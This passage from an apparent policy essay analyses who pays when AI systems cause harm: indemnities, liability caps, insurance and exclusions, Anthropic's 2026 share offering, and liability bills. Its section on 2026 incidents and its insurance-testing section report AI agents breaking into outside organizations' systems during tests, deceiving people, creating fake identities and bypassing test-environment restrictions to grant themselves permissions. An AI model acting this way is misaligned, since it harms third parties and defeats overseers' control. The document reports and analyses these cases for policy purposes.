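Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer usually doesn't know who is using the model and can't monitor them, suspend their access or make them install a safer version. A license may disclaim the developer's liability to users, but not to third parties.

A developer that gives a model away has few ways to recover its liability costs. It charges no fee that could cover them, and an indemnity in the license is worth little if the developer can't find the user. Such a developer therefore has a stronger reason to be careful than one that can pass the cost to customers, provided courts hold it liable. They may well not, because the victim must show which model caused the harm, and the developer can argue that someone else's changes were responsible.

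Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In the example above, suppose the deployer takes its own precaution but has a 50% chance of removing the developer's. The developer would then be spending $0.8 million to prevent $0.5 million of expected harm, so its precaution would no longer be worth taking. The developer's most important decision would be whether to release the model, a choice about activity level.

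A company that deploys an open-weight model can test and modify the model itself, so it depends less on what the developer tells it. It is also unlikely to have an indemnity from the developer. Google Cloud's list of models covered by its output indemnity, for example, includes Gemini but not Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Without an indemnity, a deployer that can pay for the harm it causes has a strong reason to be careful.

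### Free contracting, bargaining power and hidden information

Weil and Arnold argue that letting developers and users divide liability by contract can reduce excessive litigation. The two-party example also partly supports this freedom. Replacing a full indemnity from the deployer with one that a careless developer forfeits saves $0.2 million a year, and the companies could share that gain through the license price. If checking the developer's care would cost more than that, they are better off with the full indemnity, even though it is one-sided.

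One objection is that developers set the terms and most customers have to accept them. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* limit its liability to $1,000 and require merchants to indemnify it. Government buyers get better terms. In a version approved for American federal agencies in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the requirement that customers indemnify it and removed its liability cap for injury or death caused by its own negligence.

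The law restricts what government buyers can promise, so bargaining power may not be the only reason for this contrast. Google's public-sector agreement, for example, doesn't require customers to indemnify Google if they are prohibited from doing so. Bargaining power also doesn't have to lead to inefficient terms, because a dominant developer would earn more by choosing the terms that minimize the total cost and charging a higher price.

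Hidden information is a more serious problem, because a developer gains nothing from a safer model if the customers who take on the liability can't tell that it is safer. Weil and Arnold argue that transparency rules and outside evaluations would help companies write better contracts. OpenAI gives customers an independent audit report on request. The report covers security controls, but customers also need to know how often an agent will exceed its instructions.

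Third parties take no part in these negotiations. If their claims against the developer usually fail and the deployer can't pay, a contract that saves both companies money may leave victims with most of the loss.

### From contract terms to behavior

Large customers can negotiate private agreements, so the published terms may not apply to the deployments that could do the most damage. A developer may also choose not to enforce an indemnity against an important customer. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so the public may never learn what either company collects under its indemnities.

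A researcher could still compare customers that indemnify the developer with similar customers that don't. Those that bear more of the cost might give their agents fewer permissions or supervise them more closely. The researcher could check this using access logs, but not from the contracts alone.

The same comparison would reveal much less about how carefully the developer trains its models, because it typically sells the same model to many customers. If half of its potential losses come from customers that would repay it in full and half from customers that would repay nothing, it expects to bear half the losses when it decides how much to spend on training. Both groups then get an equally safe model, even though only one promised to repay the developer.

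## Insurance and self-insurance at frontier AI companies

A developer that can't collect from its customers has to insure its losses or pay for them itself. The largest AI developers can insure only a small part of what they might owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. According to Dey's summary for Reuters, all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses. Reuters couldn't verify the report.

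Copyright owners were suing several developers at the time. A federal judge had just given preliminary approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors, and Anthropic was reportedly paying part of it from its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, confirms that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the whole amount. A policy like OpenAI's would have paid at most a fifth of the settlement.

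The market had grown little a year later. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times, describes a policy from the reinsurer Munich Re that provides up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Developers also carry ordinary liability and cyber policies, but AI claims could exceed the limits of those policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

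The largest developers have so little cover that insurance can't yet be making them much less careful about large losses. A $300 million policy would cover 3 percent of a $10 billion liability. In the basic model, a developer that recovers 3 percent of its losses drops only precautions that cost more than 97 percent of the harm they prevent. Insurance could matter more for small losses, since the same policy would cover everything above the retention in the $40 million port case.

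### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. One risk it lists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, is that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes a related warning that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all." Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities and a rising cost of insuring its directors and officers, according to Sellers.

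Companies about to sell shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out, so these warnings aren't forecasts. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. Still, Anthropic's doubt about insurers' expertise matters as much as its doubt about their capacity, because an insurer with plenty of money but little expertise could pay victims but couldn't give safer developers a lower premium.

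### Silent cover and exclusions

Most AI insurance today is unintentional. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The industry calls this silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, gave a similar figure in a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some in the industry dismiss warnings about silent cover as part of a campaign to sell new policies.

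Silent cover weakens the incentive to take care in the same way as a flat premium. If an insurer bases a freight company's premium on its trucks and warehouses, the company pays the same amount whether or not anyone supervises its AI agent.

Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a broad version that excludes bodily injury and a narrower one that leaves physical harm covered. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies with regulators in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This count doesn't show how many policies contain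 an exclusion. AIG, for example, told Illinois regulators that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had requested.

Cyber insurance often won't fill the gap because it usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage (Digi24, *Avertismentul Anthropic*). In the port case, the freight company's cyber insurer might refuse to pay for spoiled food because the damage is physical, and its general insurer might refuse because an AI agent caused it.

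Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 to object to the exclusions, and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover. Jaymin Kim of Marsh told CNBC that AI causes familiar kinds of harm in a new way, so separating it from other risks would complicate insurance. Vikram Desai of Accenture instead compared the situation to the early cyber insurance market, when insurers removed some risks from general policies and sold separate cover for them.

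An exclusion gives a solvent deployer more reason to supervise its agents, because the deployer now bears the loss itself. If the deployer has few assets, the exclusion mainly leaves victims unpaid. The exclusion can also move the loss back to the developer if the deployer can't honor its indemnity.

### Could Anthropic pay for a catastrophe?

Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public offering then raised about $79.4 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Together these total about $237 billion, before fees and anything Anthropic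 has spent since September.

| Liability | Share of Anthropic's $237 billion | Share a $300 million policy would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million (the port case) | 0.02% | 100%, less any retention |
| $1.5 billion (the copyright settlement) | 0.6% | 20% |
| $100 billion (AIUC's estimate of the direct damage from an AI catastrophe) | 42% | 0.3% |
| $1 trillion (hypothetical) | 422% | 0.03% |

Anthropic could therefore probably pay $100 billion, so full liability is the right baseline for far larger losses than at a typical start-up. AIUC also estimates that the wider economic damage from a catastrophe could reach trillions of dollars. But much of that damage would come from insurers and investors withdrawing from AI, and courts would be unlikely to make the developer pay for that part.

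Not all of this money is spare, however. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments beyond that total. Income from customers won't cover a large judgment either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, according to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

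In bankruptcy, victims might have to share with suppliers. If Anthropic owed victims $100 billion and suppliers the full $895.4 billion, its $237 billion would pay everyone about 24 cents on the dollar. This calculation is pessimistic because suppliers could rent the computers to someone else, which would reduce their claims.

Anthropic is worth much more than its cash. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening share price briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. But this value could collapse in the same disaster that created the liability. Suppose a $2 trillion company causes $1 trillion of harm, and customers and regulators react so strongly that the whole business, including its cash, is worth only $400 billion before it pays any damages. Its owners have already lost $1.6 trillion. Liability can cost them at most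 the remaining $400 billion, so victims can recover at most 40% of their losses.

A large potential loss affects a company's behavior only if the people in charge care about it. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 percent of the ordinary shareholder vote through a special share with no economic rights. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. The trustees may well care more about safety than ordinary shareholders would, which is the purpose of the arrangement, but damages are unlikely to motivate them.

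Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's finances. The company had raised about $60 billion from investors by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It filed confidentially for its own share offering in June 2026.

### Why a captive leaves the loss with its owner

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits and has discussed forming a captive insurer. Under either arrangement, the loss would stay within the company, whereas customers pay for PG&E's reserve.

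Suppose a developer can spend $5 million a year on testing to cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, and it pays a flat premium of $20 million a year to its captive, an insurer it owns. Testing lowers the captive's expected claims by $10 million, and the developer keeps that saving as the owner, so it still tests. It would stop if it paid the same flat premium to an outside insurer, because that insurer would keep the saving.

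If the accident happens after five years, the captive has collected only $100 million. The developer has to find the other $900 million, and the first $100 million was its own money too. A reserve in a bank account works the same way. If the developer sells new shares to pay the damages, its existing owners still bear the loss through a lower share price, because new investors will pay only what the company is worth after the accident.

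A developer's captive insurer can pass part of a loss to an outside reinsurer, which insures other insurers. Suppose the captive covers the first $200 million of any accident's losses and pays a reinsurer a fixed price to cover the rest. Testing then saves the developer only $2 million a year, which is less than the testing costs, so the developer stops testing. If the captive covers the first $600 million instead, testing saves $6 million a year and the developer continues. A regulator would need to see a captive's reinsurance contracts to know whether the captive makes the developer less careful.

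A captive insurer can still help victims if the law protects its money from the parent company's other creditors. Without that protection or reinsurance, a captive adds nothing to what the developer can pay. For this reason, developers could not meet Trout's proposed insurance mandate with a captive alone.

### What the 2026 incidents cost

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three outside organizations' systems during badly configured tests. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that AI models had also deceived people, created fake identities and broken into government websites during testing.

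The organizations whose systems the agents entered presumably had to investigate and repair any damage. There appears to be no public record of either developer compensating them or of any insurer paying a claim, so the incidents provide little basis for estimating court awards or calculating premiums.

The developers' own costs are easier to identify. California is suing OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic an investigative demand. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups are also suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI held back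 a new model that had performed poorly in safety evaluations.

If neither company had paid any damages, past payments can't explain these pauses. Fear of future damages might, but the companies had other reasons to stop. Agents that escape their controls are a problem for the developer even if they harm no one outside the company, much as a meltdown ruins the operator's own reactor. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, which made their reputations unusually valuable, and regulators and politicians were watching them. Outsiders can't tell which of these motives mattered most.

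The companies emphasize safety in their own explanations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that slowing down would give researchers time to make AI systems safer. When the shares began trading, he promised to take as long as necessary and not to bend to "business or political pressure." Zvi, however, interprets the share-offering documents to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

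These other costs would give even a fully insured developer some reason to prevent incidents like these, but less reason to prevent harm that nobody is likely to trace to it.

### What insurers test before they sell a policy

Insurers often test an AI system in simulations before they cover it, and use its estimated error rate to set a price. The Wall Street Journal calls this a de facto audit of the technology. A small policy can therefore help a developer show investors and regulators that an outside company has examined the risk and risked some of its own money on its assessment.

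Testing works well for frequent, inexpensive mistakes. If an AI customer service agent completes 10,000 realistic test tasks without a serious error, an insurer can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the agent handles a million tasks a year and each error costs $2,000, claims should stay below about $600,000 a year. The insurer can set a premium on that basis and reduce it if a new safeguard lowers the error rate.

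The same test would almost certainly miss a rare disaster. Suppose one task in ten million causes a $1 billion loss. Over a million tasks a year, the expected loss is $100 million, far more than the cost of the ordinary errors. But a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 0.1 percent chance of including such a failure. An insurer that relied on the test would reward the developer for fixing small mistakes and ignore most of the risk.

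Tests are also less reliable when the system behaves unexpectedly during them. Anthropic told investors that models have bypassed restrictions on their test environments and given themselves permissions they lacked. Testing an agent with real internet access can also cause the harm the insurer is trying to measure, as the July incidents showed.

Insurers deal with some of this uncertainty by restricting what their policies cover. Bloomberg Law describes AI policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude systems whose workings the policyholder can't explain. These terms may keep an agent out of jobs it hasn't been tested for. But they can also leave the policyholder uninsured after a model update, or exclude the unexplained behavior it most wanted to insure.

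Insurers can also refuse to pay when executives ignored a known danger. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal safety report to deny cover to directors and officers. That would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems. It would also give them a reason to discourage employees from putting problems in writing, unless the insurer treated prompt reporting more leniently.

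No published data appear to show that AI insurance has reduced losses. Comparing insured and uninsured companies would be misleading, since companies that agree to insurers' testing are probably more careful already. A better study would compare losses among similar deployers whose insurers began requiring the same safeguard at different times. That might work for customer service errors, which are common, but there are too few frontier developers and too few disasters to study catastrophes this way.

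### Will insurers price AI safety well?

The trade association techUK expects insurers to charge lower premiums for safer AI systems, which would give developers a financial reason to improve them (Riedenstein 2025, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers will price safety well enough for this to work, and cite the record of cyber insurance.

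Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of the same market, reporting that cyber insurers suffered massive losses in the 2010s but adapted by raising premiums, narrowing their cover and using more data. Only using more data necessarily helps an insurer reward safer clients. An insurer can return to profit by charging everyone more and covering less, without learning which precautions work. The cyber market's recovery is therefore good evidence that insurers can survive in the AI market, but much weaker evidence that they will make AI safer.

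Trout defends insurance as a form of regulation and has a commercial interest in it, since he works for a company that underwrites AI risks. He argues that an insurer can improve developers' incentives without pricing safety perfectly, because developers are racing one another, can't pay for the worst accidents and underestimate the danger.

At today's scale, insurance can do little to reduce the pressure on AI developers to release models before their rivals. Suppose delaying a model would cut the yearly chance of a full $300 million claim from 20 percent to 10 percent. Even a premium that exactly matched the expected loss would fall by only $30 million a year. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter, so losing just 5 percent of one week's revenue would cost it $65 million. An insurer that covered all the major developers could have more influence if it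 required the same safeguard from each, since no developer would then fall behind a rival by complying.

Today's insurance also doesn't correct for frontier developers' limited assets. It could do so only by covering losses a developer couldn't pay itself. Anthropic could pay a $300 million claim many times over, so a policy of that size would only replace its own money. For a start-up with $20 million in assets, Munich Re's $50 million policy could pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear, and the premium could give the start-up a reason to reduce that harm.

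Even a small policy could help a large developer by countering overconfidence. An insurer with its own money at risk has less reason than the developer to assume that a new model is safe, and it might ask questions that expose a problem the developer's staff had overlooked. But an insurer that doesn't understand the technology may be overconfident too, and one that wants a famous client may not ask difficult questions. For now, Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts fit the AI insurance market better than Trout's hopes. His case depends mainly on larger policies and better-informed insurers, which the market hasn't yet produced.

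## Laws and bills on limiting or shifting AI liability

A developer can pass a loss on to insurers, customers or investors only if the law first makes the developer liable for it. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate," as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

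Existing law may not make developers liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human and leave nobody liable. Eastland (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. To fill these gaps, some legislators have proposed making developers pay for more of the harm, while others have proposed protecting them from liability.

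### Europe's strict liability for software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems used online, as a product, so an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

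Under the new directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit what a developer owes a victim. The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million, but the new one doesn't include that option.

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can recover from the others under national law. Suppose a flawed model and a badly designed app together injure people, who win €10 million from the app's maker. If the court considers the model's developer 60 percent responsible, the app's maker can claim €6 million from the developer. This can encourage companies to take more care, because it moves the cost toward the company that caused more of the harm.

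But the directive restricts contracts only as they affect the victim. The developer and the app's maker can still agree that the app's maker will bear the whole €10 million. The directive provides for one such agreement, in which a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product gives up the right to recover from that company.

Developers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has removed this defense. An AI developer might well use the defense if a model behaved in a way no known test would have revealed.

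The directive covers only harm to individuals, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The cold-storage business in the port case could not use it to recover the $40 million of spoiled food, although anyone who ate the food and fell ill might have a claim. European businesses harmed by an AI agent have to rely on other national law, usually negligence.

### American bills that would make developers pay more

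Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 30, 2025, to apply product liability to AI. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, saying parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Under the bill, a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

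If the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer might have to pay in its place. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the deployer could then seek repayment of the developer's share. That right is worth little against such a developer. The bill would therefore give deployers a reason to avoid poorly funded developers and foreign models, and give victims a second company to collect from.

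Senator Marsha Blackburn released a broader discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, on March 18, 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) says developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for physical, financial and reputational harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable," the victim wouldn't have to show that a safer one existed. This provision resembles Ramakrishnan's argument that releasing a model can itself be negligent. The draft would also preserve the common law, including ordinary negligence claims.

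Blackburn's draft would make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm. Suppose a court in the port case finds the freight company 75 percent responsible and the developer 25 percent, and the freight company has $2 million and no insurance. If each company owed only its own share, the developer would pay $10 million and the cold-storage business would collect $12 million of its $40 million loss. Under joint liability, the developer would pay $38 million and the cold-storage business would collect its full loss. This would give the developer a strong reason to limit what agents can do for customers that couldn't pay for an accident.

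Two proposals from October 2026 are narrower. One is Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on October 7 (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability would give them more reason than a negligence rule does to hold back a dangerous product.

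Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a test closer to negligence, under which developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused hacking damage. If an agent got past reasonable safeguards, its victims would need some other basis for suing the developer.

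Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison. As Parsons observed of criminal penalties in general, this one could still deter even if the company recovered every dollar it paid in damages. It could also make executives too cautious, or make employees reluctant to record what they know about an agent's hacking abilities, since liability would depend on that knowledge.

### What a ban on waivers would leave in place

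Blackburn's draft would make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability. The AI LEAD Act would also bar developers from requiring deployers to waive their rights. A court could use such a rule to strike down a term that caps a developer's liability at a year's fees. In the port case, the freight company could then recover more than $500,000 from the developer.

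It is less clear that either ban would stop a customer from promising to indemnify the developer, since that promise leaves the victim's claim intact and only settles who bears the cost afterward. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes businesses caught between legislators who want AI companies to pay and a large provider whose terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

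If a customer fully indemnifies the developer and has enough money to pay, the developer could bear none of the loss, even under a very strict liability law. A bill meant to prevent this would have to restrict indemnities directly, for example by voiding them when the developer was careless. A complete ban might go too far because, as in the two-party example, an indemnity that a careless developer forfeits can make both companies take care.

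### Illinois's proposed shield for catastrophes

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham in February 2026 as SB 3444, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" without shifting that liability to anyone else. The shield would cover negligent developers, but not those that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would need to have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and to have followed the protocol before releasing the model.

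A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. An agent that shut down a power grid on its own could meet the second condition.

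The shield begins at the threshold, so it would give developers a financial reason not to keep damage below it. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of doing exactly $1 billion of damage, and the developer could install a shutdown system that halves the damage. The system would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. But under the shield, a negligent developer would owe nothing for the $1 billion disaster and could owe the full $500 million for the smaller one. Installing the system would therefore add $10 million a year to the developer's expected liability, on top of the system's own cost.

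Nobody outside the company would have to check its safety work. The protocol had to say "whether and how" the developer would use third parties to assess risks, so a developer could presumably say it wouldn't use any. It could also redact trade secrets. A developer that promised testing and then skipped it would risk losing the shield, because following the protocol was a condition of keeping it. Developers would therefore have a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise as little as the law allowed.

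The bill would also treat a developer as having met the conditions if it had a similar protocol and agreed either to follow the EU's safety requirements or to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal agreement had to give the agency access, but the model didn't have to pass any evaluation. A developer could skip the protocol and report for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in risk between that model and one it had already evaluated.

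The shield would also have applied to a developer that complied with another state's substantially similar safety framework. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a company might have qualified in Illinois without doing anything new. Illinois would then have given up its residents' claims without getting any additional safety work.

OpenAI supported the bill, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Wired. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls this a shift for the company, which had mostly opposed restrictive bills, and reports that critics considered the measure unusually permissive. The bill's text accepts European, federal or other states' standards, which would let a developer follow one set of safety rules instead of several.

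However, rules can be consistent without a liability shield, and the size of the losses doesn't justify starting the shield at $1 billion. A $1 billion judgment would take about 0.4 percent of the $237 billion that Anthropic had after its share offering, so the threat of paying it could affect the company's decisions. Limiting liability makes more sense for the part of a loss that exceeds a developer's assets, but the shield would also remove the developer's reason to protect the assets it has.

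Victims would fare badly under the bill, which set up no compensation fund and required no insurance. They could still try to sue the deployer or the person who used the model, but a terrorist who built a weapon probably couldn't pay a thousand injured people. California's Wildfire Fund, by contrast, pays victims even when the utility's shareholders owe nothing.

The deadlines for the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) were extended several times before the Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22 with no recorded vote. A rival Illinois bill, *SB3502*, would instead impose product liability on AI developers.

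Governor JB Pritzker signed a different Illinois safety law on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). From 2028, large developers will need an outside audit every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law gives victims no right to sue over violations, so they still have to bring ordinary claims such as negligence. The law will require the outside checks that SB 3444 lacked, but it won't give developers immunity for undergoing them.

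### Protection in exchange for certification

Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI policy, proposes that certified AI developers owe no damages when customers misuse their models. *Liability for Misuse of Models* sets out his plan, in which a government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Each developer could choose whether to join, and its certifier would audit it once a year.

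Certification wouldn't protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. For example, Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding people. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore fall outside his safe harbor.

Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't pay when a customer uses the phone to commit fraud. The comparison is less convincing if the developer could easily have prevented the misuse. An AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and suspend customers who keep making them, whereas a phone company doesn't listen to its customers' calls. Still, the safe harbor may remove less liability than it seems to. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that legal experts in a panel discussion thought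 liability might already be harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong.

Whether certified developers would stay careful depends on the audits. Suppose all the harm in the running example comes from customer misuse, and a developer that fails an audit loses its protection for the following year. While certified, it spends $5 million on testing and expects to pay no damages. Without certification, testing and expected damages together cost it $15 million. Skipping the tests saves $5 million now but risks an extra cost of $10 million next year, so the developer tests only if the audit would catch the skipped tests more than half the time. If a careless developer could also lose protection for the accident itself, a 25 percent chance of losing that protection would be enough, as in the earlier conduct test.

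The certifiers also need an incentive to be strict. Ball wants several of them to compete because he thinks private organizations would keep up with the technology better than a government agency, and that interest groups could capture a single regulator more easily. But certifiers may compete for clients by being lenient. To deter this, Ball proposes that the government could revoke the license of a certifier that ignored violations, ending protection for all its clients. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, though they could also lose their protection because of a rival's misconduct.

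*Liability for Misuse of Models* argues that certifiers should have to post money they would lose if they did their job badly, since the fear of losing future business may not be enough to keep them strict. The money could also compensate victims when the person who misused the model can't pay. Ball's basic plan, as the essay describes it, has no such source of compensation.

Ball mentions an optional threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, above which protection would weaken or disappear. The essay proposes a compulsory and much lower threshold, perhaps two or three times $23.8 million, which it gives as the median award among very large American injury verdicts. Either threshold would protect a developer from ordinary claims, but the developer could still be liable for a disaster, which is the reverse of SB 3444.

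The table assumes that a customer uses a model to build a chemical weapon, that few people are hurt, and that a court would otherwise hold the negligent developer liable for all the property damage. It also assumes that the developer meets each scheme's conditions and wasn't reckless or grossly negligent. In the last column, protection disappears above $500 million.

| Property damage | Owed with no shield | Owed under SB 3444 | Owed under Ball's basic plan | Owed under Ball's plan with a threshold |
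|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $700 million | $700 million | $700 million | Nothing | $700 million |
| $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |

With a threshold, Ball's plan would preserve the developer's incentive to prevent the largest losses, up to the limit of its assets. It would do less for victims of smaller crimes, even though the developer could most easily pay for their losses.

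Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a narrower bill that would give developers immunity when licensed professionals, such as doctors and engineers, use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model card and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS. These disclosures are meant to show doctors a model's limits so they can decide when to trust it. Patients could still sue the doctor, and because doctors usually carry insurance, patients would be more likely to collect than the victims of an anonymous attacker. But the developer would have less reason to fix a faulty model, and the doctor can't retrain it.

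### Federal safety bills that mostly leave liability alone

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Hill's *House lawmakers introduce draft for national AI framework* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have overridden state rules on AI model development for three years but expressly preserved common law and other general laws.

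The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the bill overrides state law only on the catastrophic-risk issues it addresses, and lists consumer protection and child safety among the powers states would keep. Ordinary negligence claims therefore seem likely to survive. A state law that created special liability for AI catastrophes might be more likely to be overridden, because it would cover the same risks as the bill. In September, Trahan was still urging a House committee to take up the bill, as Whitford (2026) reports in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

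Anthropic began showing lawmakers a draft AI safety bill in October. It would require independent evaluations and let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Neither Baker Botts nor CNA mentions changes to victims' claims or who pays them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

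Both bills could still affect liability by producing evidence. To prove negligence, a victim could use an audit report showing that the developer knew about a flaw and released the model anyway, if the report was public or a court ordered the developer to hand it over. Insurers could use the same report to charge that developer more. If a federal law overrode a state's disclosure law and required less disclosure, victims and insurers could have less evidence, even though every victim kept the right to sue.

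## Insurance mandates, pools and public backstops proposed for frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act would make large AI developers hire auditors, but an auditor that missed a danger wouldn't have to pay for the harm. Several researchers want to settle in advance who would pay for an AI catastrophe, and the possible payers they name include insurers, rival developers, investors and the government. None of these schemes has been put into practice, so the case for each depends on theory and on what happened in other industries.

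### Damages for near misses

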